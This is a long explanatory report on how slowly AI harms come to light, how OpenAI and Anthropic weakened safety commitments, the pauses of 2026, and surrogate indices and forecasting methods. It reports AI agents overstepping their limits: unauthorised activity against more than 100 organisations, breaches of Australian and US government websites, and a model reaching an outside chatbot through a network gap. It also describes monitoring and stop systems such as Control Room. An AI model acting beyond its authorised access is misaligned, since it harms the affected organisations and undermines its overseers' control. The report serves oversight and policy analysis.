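|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack | 9 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| Australia hears of the Medicare breach | 83 | 4 | 1 |
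| OpenAI notices the uploaded file | At least 206 | 10 | 3 |
| A lawsuit follows the release of GPT-4o | 470 | 22 | 8 |

A developer can learn from an attack like the one on Hugging Face before its next release, but it would have to pause releases for more than a year to do the same with a harm that takes 15 months to reach a court.

Testing before release is meant to reveal some of these effects earlier, but testers have had less time as models have become more capable. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had only days for some evaluations, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. A test lasting a few days would miss such capabilities unless better tools now find them faster.

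Belfield suggests that developers also announce when they expect a training run to start and finish. Government institutes could then have staff and tests ready on the day the model is finished, which would make better use of a short testing period. But rivals could use the same dates to bring their own releases forward. Sharing the dates only with governments would avoid this, but customers and journalists could not then check whether the testers got the promised time. Under either arrangement, outside testers would not have caught the Medicare breach, because it happened before they would normally have seen the model.

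### The incidents that are missing

The eight incidents at the start of this section were all detected, disclosed and reported in the press, so they are not a random sample. By 26 September, OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Most of those cases have no published timeline, and some may be trivial. For instance, one of the four Australian sites that OpenAI named appears to have lost nothing that wasn't already public.

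Incidents with long lags are especially likely to be missing. Suppose that one incident happens at the start of every month, and that a third of them come to light after one month, a third after four months and a third after ten. The true average lag is five months. After a year, 12 incidents have happened, and on average eight are known: four with a lag of one month, three with a lag of four months and one with a lag of ten. The average lag of the known cases is only 3.25 months, because the four missing incidents all have lags of four or ten months.

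Statisticians call this right truncation, and it gets worse when incidents become more frequent. If the rate in the example triples after six months, 24 incidents happen in the year and 14 are known at the end, with an average lag of only 2.7 months. Discovery is no faster than before, but more of the incidents are recent, and of those, only the ones discovered quickly are known by the end of the year.

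One remedy is to count only incidents that happened long enough ago for all of them to have surfaced. In the example, the three incidents at least ten months old give the correct average of five months. But this works only if the longest possible lag is known and every incident eventually surfaces. At the end of 2026, it would also leave out almost all the cases in the table, since most happened after March.

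OpenAI's review of its agents' testing goes back only to November 2025, so by October 2026 it could not have found a lag longer than about 11 months. The company was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data and expected the work to take months, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. More cases from the first half of 2026 may therefore still appear, with longer lags than those already known.

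The 2026 dates may understate how long past incidents took to surface, but they may also overstate how long similar incidents will take in future. Developers weren't looking systematically for this kind of incident until July 2026, and when they began, they found several months' worth of old cases at once. The lags were real, but they were partly due to the late start of the search. A developer that now monitors its agents continuously should find similar incidents sooner, as OpenAI apparently did in New South Wales.

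A search that finds no harm is also limited evidence that none occurred. Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found no evidence that its models had breached Australian government websites. That is reassuring about breaches that leave a clear record in a transcript, but it is only weak evidence against harms that happen after a conversation ends, such as those from bad advice that a user follows a year later. Developers' logs don't record when such harms occur, so waiting longer would not add them to the table.

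## What became of AI companies' commitments and pauses

A developer can take months to learn of a harm, but it knows immediately whether it has kept its own promise. Outsiders often can't find out, partly because companies don't publish the evidence and partly because many of their promises are so vague that no action would clearly break them.

### What two audits could check

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models can do. They intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

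Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked all 16 companies against them, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described; news reports and leaks didn't count.

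The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they earned 17% of the available points and 11 of the 16 earned none.

A company could score low despite keeping its promises, because only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. A company with good defences against theft may prefer not to describe them, and some of the signatories hardly develop models of their own. If everything the companies published is true, they may have done anywhere between 53% and 100% of what they promised. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments had changed their behaviour, because they might have taken the same precautions anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories report publicly on what they have done about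 each commitment, for instance after six months.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the wording of companies' promises, not whether the companies kept them. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

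A company could have scored 54% by copying the best practice among its peers on every criterion, without meeting the standards of the nuclear industry, which may be too much to ask of a young industry. The gap between the median score and what a company could have scored this way was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median there was 20%, compared with a possible 75%. Appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor requires no scientific breakthrough, so the immaturity of AI safety research doesn't explain this gap well.

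Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. If a company promises to consider a pause when the risk becomes unacceptable, and then carries on, even an auditor with full access to its records couldn't prove a breach, so the promise's compliance lag is infinite. The company may have considered a pause and decided against it, or it may never have thought the risk unacceptable.

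All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without a stated limit, a company can loosen its safeguards while claiming its standards are the same. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. If a company doesn't record what it changed and why, outsiders can't easily tell whether it made a sensible correction or backed away from its commitment.

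California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to write ones that nobody could prove they had broken. A legislature could limit this effect by specifying what a framework must contain.

### Three promises that changed

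Three of the best-known promises were specific enough for outsiders to notice when companies changed them. The table lists the reason each company gave at the time.

| Promise | Made | Intended term | Changed | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of its computing power for the Superalignment team | July 2023 | Four years | May 2024, when OpenAI dissolved the team | To integrate the work into its other research |
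| OpenAI: set safeguards for set capabilities | December 2023 | No end date | April 2025, when OpenAI allowed itself to adjust to rivals | A rival might release a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic: a pause if its safeguards aren't ready | September 2023 | No end date | February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the pledge | Stopping alone wouldn't help, and the pledge distorted its decisions |

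### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to find out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It aimed to do this within four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023.

OpenAI didn't explain how it would count the 20%. If it promised a fixed amount of computing power, that amount would quickly become a smaller share of the total as the company's computing power grew. In Gan's model of a leading developer, computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, 20% in July 2023 would fall to about 6% by May 2024 and less than 0.1% by July 2027.

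The team lasted about ten months. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

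In August 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This differed from the promise OpenAI made in July 2023, although he presented them as the same. Safety efforts can include filters and security tests for products already on sale, so OpenAI could keep the new promise without doing the research it had originally announced. Outsiders would need OpenAI's internal records to check whether it kept either promise.

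The benefit of the team's work was years away, while the products that needed the same chips earned money immediately. A company with a present bias would favour the products, and a patient company might too if it expected the revenue to pay for more safety research later. But neither OpenAI nor Leike gave a lack of results as the reason for the change, and the team had published its first substantial paper within six months.

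### Permission to follow a less careful rival

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that allows it to adjust the required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to make sure that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

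The argument for the clause is that a safeguard prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But this reasoning is less convincing when several companies use it. Suppose five developers have safeguards rated 10 and a sixth, careless developer has safeguards rated 4. Each of the five can argue that lowering its own rating to 5 would add little risk, because attackers already have access to the sixth model. Once all five have done so, attackers can choose among six poorly protected models. If a government then forces the careless developer to withdraw its model, the five with weakened safeguards are still on the market.

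Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors in this way, and warn that this could lead them to weaken their standards collectively. Developers can also rarely inspect each other's safeguards, so a company using the clause might lower its own in response to a rival that is more careful than it looks.

The duty to announce an adjustment is a strength because it shortens the compliance lag for the change itself. The duty didn't apply when OpenAI's model Astra approached the Critical threshold in August 2026, because OpenAI tightened its security requirements instead. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says this came at great cost and delay to its frontier research. One case in which OpenAI didn't lower its standards isn't enough to show how it would behave if a rival were about to overtake it.

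### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the set of safeguards each would require. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

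Anthropic's pledge had an exception from the start, which the company later widened. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, the first version allowed weaker restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the pledge to be binding.

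Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 24 February 2026, no longer contains the pledge to pause. Anthropic promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, which include filters against misuse and controls on who can reach the model weights. More demanding measures, such as protection strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing the weights, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will adopt stronger measures if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The new version also adds periodic risk reports and safety goals that are public but not binding.

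One of Anthropic's two main reasons was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals didn't, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

The other reason was that the pledge distorted Anthropic's decisions. Under the old policy, finding that a model had passed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so staff had a strong incentive not to declare the threshold passed when test results were ambiguous. A company that only has to describe the risk in a report can more easily be honest about it. But it can also more easily continue after an alarming result, so the change improves information about the risk while weakening the response to it.

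Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, were initially negative about the new version but came to see it more favourably. They had already considered an actual pause unlikely, and they think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to maintain a promise it won't honour. But they also argue that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit pledge would have attracted attention from the public and perhaps from regulators, while a risk report that justifies going ahead would attract much less.

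Critics object that a promise isn't binding if its maker can rewrite it at any time. Anthropic could say it never broke the pledge, because it changed the policy first. Outsiders who had relied on the pledge, for instance in deciding whether to work for the company or support it, were no better off for that. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replied to such criticism that he had always expected the policy to change dramatically and had mainly hoped voluntary promises would lead to regulation. His earlier primer on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment suggested exceptions for cases in which a rival doesn't take part.

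A notice period closed the whole gap in the earlier example of present bias, but it might have done little here, because Anthropic's rivals would have been just as close a month later. It would at least have given regulators, customers and staff time to object before the change took effect.

Anthropic's pledge lasted 29 months. The company kept the protections it had already built but dropped its promises of more expensive ones. This fits the general pattern that people find a precaution easier to continue once the initial work is done. It doesn't fit the simple explanation that Anthropic lost interest because nothing bad had happened. The company said the risks required a response from the whole industry.

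### What Anthropic told investors

A company can face legal action if it misleads investors when it sells shares, so its registration statement is a useful check on what it says elsewhere. Anthropic filed its statement, known as an S-1, on 26 October 2026. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on techtrenches.dev, Anthropic warned in the filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

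*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by thezvi, reaches a similar conclusion about competition. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but it presented the rest of its proposed slowdown as something for the whole industry. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its research. The filing thus supports the first reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge.

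Anthropic also touched on late feedback in its S-1, warning that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It listed this as a risk to its business, not as a reason for changing a commitment. Companies list almost anything that could go wrong in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning doesn't show how much weight managers gave to it.

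Under version 3.0, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to protect the company's mission, must approve some decisions to go ahead with a model. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, its approval is a weaker safeguard, because these are the people it is supposed to restrain.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026, although they had loosened earlier promises. The table leaves out Anthropic's 14-day waiting rule, which applies to each new frontier model and has no end date. A dash means the information is missing.

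| What stopped | Trigger | Start | End | Condition for resuming | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos | – | February | June | – | – |
| OpenAI: internal use of a model for long tasks | Failures that its tests had missed | By 20 July | – | – | – |
| OpenAI: frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Attack on Hugging Face | July | In stages | A safety check of each task | OpenAI |
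| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | Astra's possible Critical capability | 7 August | In stages | A move to more secure systems | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models due for release | Hugging Face and Astra | – | After two weeks | Safer test environments and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Hugging Face and Astra | By 18 August | 28 August | Better evidence of alignment from smaller runs | OpenAI |
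| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Followed the break-ins it disclosed on 30 July | By 31 August | – | – | – |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A model reached an outside chatbot | 20 September for one run, about 25 September for the rest | 1 October | A verified repair and further attack tests | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | 28 September | None announced | – | OpenAI |
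| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | November | January at the earliest | Satisfactory progress on safety | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Need for better safeguards | By 30 November | – | Better detection of misuse | Anthropic |

In every case with a known checker, the company that stopped the work also decided when to start it again.

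OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal use of a model in July after staff noticed new kinds of failure in everyday use that its evaluations had not caught. OpenAI then used these failures to build new evaluations. The problem was found because a limited group had used the model for real work, much as Gans's model of learning through use would predict.

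The August measures affected reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a developer rewards a model for doing tasks well. When OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, it said its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run ten days later, according to its post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI didn't publish the test results that the run had to meet, so outsiders can't judge whether ten days was long enough.

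OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra under the Critical clause of its *Preparedness Framework*. This is the only pause in the table that clearly followed from an earlier if-then commitment. Most of the other pauses were responses to events or new decisions. Anthropic began to hold back Mythos in the same month that it dropped its pledge to pause. A written promise is therefore a poor predictor of whether a company will stop, at least in this small set of cases.

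OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in response to tests. It halted the rollout on 28 September over safety concerns raised by its own researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The model had done worse in safety tests than its predecessor, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The decision came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and the evidence behind it arrived before any customer had used the model.

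### How long the September pause lasted

Reports disagree about the date of the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause. CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates it to 2 September, while NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* dates it to 20 September. The second date is almost certainly correct, because cash.ch's *Nach Hacks* reports OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October after an eleven-day pause.

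OpenAI stopped the affected training run first and decided only later to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, according to its statement quoted by NDTV Profit. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that the wider decision came a few hours after OpenAI had disclosed other incidents on a Friday. That Friday was 25 September, so the other work probably stopped for about six days, compared with eleven for the affected run.

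The two dates also explain why reports give different triggers. Teknisk Ukeblad links the pause to agents that had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, the subject of Friday's disclosure. OpenAI itself cited the gap in its network controls. Public embarrassment may have affected when the wider pause began, but in both accounts a visible incident came first.

The September incident also tested a promise OpenAI had made on 18 August. Under its new procedure for the most serious alerts, staff were expected to stop the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In September, an automatic safety switch failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit. The delay doesn't prove a breach, because OpenAI may not have classed this alert as one of the most serious at first. But because the time limit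 is precise, outsiders can ask whether OpenAI met it, which they couldn't do if OpenAI had promised only to respond promptly.

OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a system that can stop any research task within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The software that runs a model has to get permission from Control Room before the model produces an answer. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop too, without anyone having to decide to stop them. However, the system doesn't determine when a problem is serious enough for a pause, and it can't stop OpenAI's managers from approving a risky task.

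OpenAI also replaced live internet access in frontier training with stored copies of web pages, so this precaution will continue after the pause without a new decision each day. The drawback is that models learn to use a copy of the web instead of the real one. OpenAI's August monitoring measures use computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the model activity they cover.

OpenAI announced on 23 October, according to The Straits Times, that it had resumed training 22 days earlier. The pause had lasted at most 11 days, so the delay in announcing the restart was at least twice as long as the pause. For three weeks, anyone who wanted to object to the restart, or who had slowed down because OpenAI had, was working with outdated information.

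### A delay without an incident

Anthropic delayed pre-training because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay is unusual because, according to the same passage, no safety or security incident caused it.

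Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its S-1, more than a month before Amodei's essay of 30 November. In the filing, the company said it had recently decided to postpone pre-training "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. Techtrenches.dev accepts that something probably did move, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk, but argues that nobody outside Anthropic could see the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides what counts as enough progress.

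The delay is also limited because smaller-scale research continues and will offset some of the lost time, though far from all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). However, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

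Anthropic's 14-day waiting rule is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes as a legal minimum for the industry. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The rule exempts alignment and security research, and Anthropic decides what counts as either. Amodei presents the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That is more candid than the old pledge, but it means Anthropic can end the measures without breaking its word.

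The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the essay is even weaker evidence that investors reward caution than it first seems. According to Techtrenches.dev, the index provider MSCI added the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The shares had risen about 7% in the morning, and it is impossible to say how much the delay contributed to either rise.

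Amodei (2026) describes a different reward in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims those companies then become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a developer gets part of the benefit of a precaution within months, even if the harm it prevents would have been years away. In a sceptical response, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suggests that some candidates may mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

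A reputation for caution also helps a company recruit, even if its precautions don't work. Eleven companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, which is consistent with Amodei's account, but governments were also pressing for such frameworks. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now copy Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause.

### Proposals to slow down together

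By the end of 2026, leaders of both companies were proposing limits that would also apply to their rivals. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they could monitor their models better. He proposed that they decide in advance how to measure progress and what a developer would have to show before going further.

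One possible measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options, and GPT-4's to a choice among 2.5. Pachocki expects that new capabilities may appear at values of 0.68 to 0.70, or about two options, but he doesn't know which ones and doesn't propose this range as the limit.

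Perplexity is available as soon as pre-training ends, so a limit based on it would have a short compliance lag. But each company uses different data, and post-training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured earlier. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. No company had agreed to the proposal in his essay when Exame reported on it.

Amodei proposes legal limits, with regulators blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. He gives no values for the thresholds. A few hours after his essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans an AI system could become. These plans respond to the problem Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge, but they wouldn't by themselves shorten the time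 it takes to learn whether a limit has prevented harm.

### Incidents, rivals and late results

All three promises in the earlier table changed before the attack on Hugging Face became public in July 2026, and almost all the pauses came afterwards. We would expect this order if companies gave too little weight to dangers that hadn't yet appeared. Precautions in the laboratory experiments also weakened in quiet periods.

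Over the same period, the models also became much better at breaking into computer networks, which alone could have led a careful company to stop more often. Anthropic held back Mythos before any of the summer's incidents became public. Even Anthropic's later delay wasn't fully independent of events. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer and that safety work needed time to catch up.

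Several of OpenAI's pauses clearly followed visible incidents, but cases in which companies carried on after a warning are harder to find. One known case is from 27 June, when OpenAI's staff decided not to stop an evaluation after an alert about activity related to the later break-in. An incident may therefore need to be public or obviously serious before it leads to a pause. Nobody outside the companies knows how many smaller warnings they dismissed, so the table can't show how likely an incident is to cause a pause.

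The pauses with a visible cause also tended to be short. OpenAI could look for the gap in its network, repair it and attack the repaired system within days. Anthropic's delay has a broader goal and will last at least six weeks. Its release of Mythos took about four months. The sample is small, but it suggests that quick feedback can both start a pause and end it early, because the developer soon has evidence that the immediate problem is gone. That evidence is little help in judging a slower problem, such as a habit the model learned in training.

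The evidence points much more strongly to competition than to late results as the reason companies broke or weakened their promises. Anthropic named competition as a reason, and OpenAI wrote it into the clause on rivals. In the Superalignment case, Leike's complaint about products suggests commercial pressure, although OpenAI gave an organisational reason. Neither company said in any of the three cases that it had changed its promise because the benefits were taking too long to appear.

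Late results may still have made these changes easier. If Anthropic's pledge had visibly prevented one serious attack a year, its rivals would have been just as close, but Anthropic would have found it harder to tell customers and regulators that the pledge wasn't worth keeping. Instead, the competitive pressure was visible, but nobody could point to an attack that the pledge had prevented. The companies' public statements can't show how much this mattered.

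A better test would compare promises that face the same competition but show results at different speeds. The Responsible Scaling Policy comes close, because Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections but dropped its promise to protect against theft by foreign governments. Filters against misuse produce results every day, while prevented thefts can't be observed. But the protections Anthropic kept also cost less, were already in place and were technically feasible, whereas Karnofsky argued that the strongest security measures weren't currently possible for anyone. Any of these differences could explain Anthropic's choice, even if the delay in results played no part.

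## Early indicators and forecasts that stand in for late results

Developers and regulators who can't wait for a late result can use an early indicator, a measure available sooner that people use to predict that result. For example, drug regulators approve some cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, although later trials often fail to confirm that patients benefit. Where there is nothing to measure yet, skilled forecasters can estimate the result instead. But people still need some late results to check whether either method works.

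### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into a single prediction. They use two sets of data. One comes from an experiment in which the late outcome isn't known yet. The other, the reference data, covers people whose early results and late outcome are both known. The reference data give the surrogate index:

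index = average late outcome of people in the reference data with the same early results and background

The experiment then gives the effect:

estimated long-term effect = average index of treated people − average index of untreated people

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the reference data, each extra maths point is associated with $100 more in yearly adult earnings, and each extra reading point with $50. The estimated effect of smaller classes on yearly earnings is then 4 × $100 + 2 × $50, or $500, and this estimate is available decades before the pupils' careers end.

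The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** the treated and untreated people in the experiment differ only by chance or in ways that the researchers can adjust for.
- **Surrogacy:** the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early results. If smaller classes also teach pupils to cooperate, and this raises their earnings but not their test scores, the index misses part of the benefit.
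- **Comparability:** the same early results predict the same late outcome in both sets of data.

Surrogacy can also fail when a hidden factor affects both the surrogate and the later outcome. Motivated pupils, for example, may score higher and later earn more, so the reference data overstate the effect of a higher score on earnings. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such factors can make a surrogate index overestimate long-term effects, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a method to handle them.

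Athey and colleagues tested their index on a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, 4,405 people chosen at random took part and 1,040 served as a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. They set the late Riverside results aside and tried to predict this figure from the early results, using reference data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego.

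| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Prediction from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find, so the effect was large at first and then faded. Anyone who assumed that the effect in the first six quarters would continue would have predicted almost twice the true effect. The index did much better because it accounted for how long early jobs usually last. Its prediction for earnings was also close, at $239 a quarter when the actual figure was $249.

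Athey and colleagues knew that six quarters of early results were enough to predict the long-term effect only because they had all nine years of results. Someone who stopped after two quarters would have predicted about half the true effect. The full data also let them test their assumptions. With six quarters of early results, surrogacy held but comparability failed. People in Riverside later had an employment rate about one percentage point lower than people elsewhere with the same early results and background. The prediction may still have been good because a gap that is equal for treated and untreated people cancels out when the two groups are compared.

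Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points. Without the comparability assumption, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. The estimate therefore depends mostly on these assumptions, and the early data alone couldn't show whether the programme helped.

A test in business also favoured the index. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index's predictions with revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the predicted effect was indistinguishable from the actual one. Targeting customers based directly on revenue from the first one to six months did no detectably better than the company's existing policy.

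Companies often use a simpler stand-in, the "autosurrogate" described in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026). It is the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. In Riverside, the right factor after six quarters was about 0.55, but nobody could have worked that out from those six quarters.

Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that researchers have checked against late results. AI developers could try this for common harms, such as fraud, by comparing each model's test scores at release with the fraud traced to it a year later. But a developer has perhaps a dozen past models to learn from, rather than 13,725 people, and each model differs from the last. For catastrophes, there are no late results to build an index from.

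### Fewer complaints, more harm

An indicator can move in the wrong direction. Suppose a health chatbot gives dangerous advice to 1,000 of every million users. Some immediately flag the answer. The others follow the advice, and any harm appears over the next year. With every past version, 40% of these users flagged the answer, so 600 people followed the advice for every 400 flags, or 1.5 people per flag.

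A new version gives dangerous advice to 1,200 users, but it sounds more confident and only a quarter of them flag the advice, so flags fall from 400 to 300. The company assumes that 1.5 users follow dangerous advice for every one who flags it. It therefore expects the number who follow the advice to fall from 600 to 450, but the number rises to 900.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The surrogate fails here because the confident tone affects harm in a way that the number of flags doesn't capture. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* gives a similar case, in which users spend more time on a service at first but more of them eventually leave.

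A second indicator would solve the problem in this example. If doctors checked a random sample of answers, they would estimate that 1,200 users had received dangerous advice. Subtracting the 300 who flagged it leaves the correct figure of 900 who did not. In practice, a company rarely knows which second indicator it needs until the first has misled it.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

People who forecast whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 may never find out how accurate they were, unlike people who forecast next month's oil price. Without a score, they can't learn from their errors or be rewarded for careful work. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) describes existential risk forecasting as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies".

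Forecasts of what a safety commitment will achieve are even harder to score, because nobody can observe the world both with and without the commitment. Asking for separate forecasts of the risk in each case can also mislead. Suppose that, without a pause in training, the yearly risk of a serious incident is 10% in calm years and 40% in alarming ones. If companies pause only in alarming years, and pausing halves the risk to 20%, a good forecaster would give 20% for years with a pause and 10% for years without one, which would wrongly suggest that pauses cause incidents.

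In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) ask forecasters what would happen if a policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. The difference between this forecast and a baseline forecast is the policy's estimated effect. To motivate the forecasters to work hard, the researchers divide them into two groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

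In the paper's model, each forecaster cares about the truth (with weight α) and about the prize (with weight π). The best forecast to submit is

forecast = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) ÷ (α + π)

If a forecaster's best guess at what the others think is their own estimate, they do best by reporting that estimate. But if they believe the risk is 30%, expect everyone else to say 10%, and weight the two equally, they do best by reporting 20%. The method can therefore discourage people from reporting a correct but unpopular view.

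Forecasters could also coordinate on an answer that takes no effort. If everyone said that pandemics would kill nobody in the next century, everyone would win the prize. Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people with strong track records, keeping team membership anonymous and requiring visible contributions to the discussion. If the others know that at least one forecaster always does the work, they can no longer count on winning with the effortless answer.

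### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions that would be settled by the end of the month, on topics such as the weather, share prices and COVID-19. One randomly chosen group could win money for forecasts close to the actual outcomes. Another could win money for forecasts close to those of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In a control group, the researchers picked the winners at random.

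The two groups offered an accuracy prize had almost the same median error on the main measure (−0.53 and −0.52 on a standardised scale where lower is better), and both did better than the control group (−0.34). The group scored on actual outcomes did slightly better on a broader measure that also covered how uncertain people said they were. Reciprocal scoring thus got people to make roughly the same effort as ordinary scoring, but the questions had answers within a month, so the results can't show how well people forecast decades ahead.

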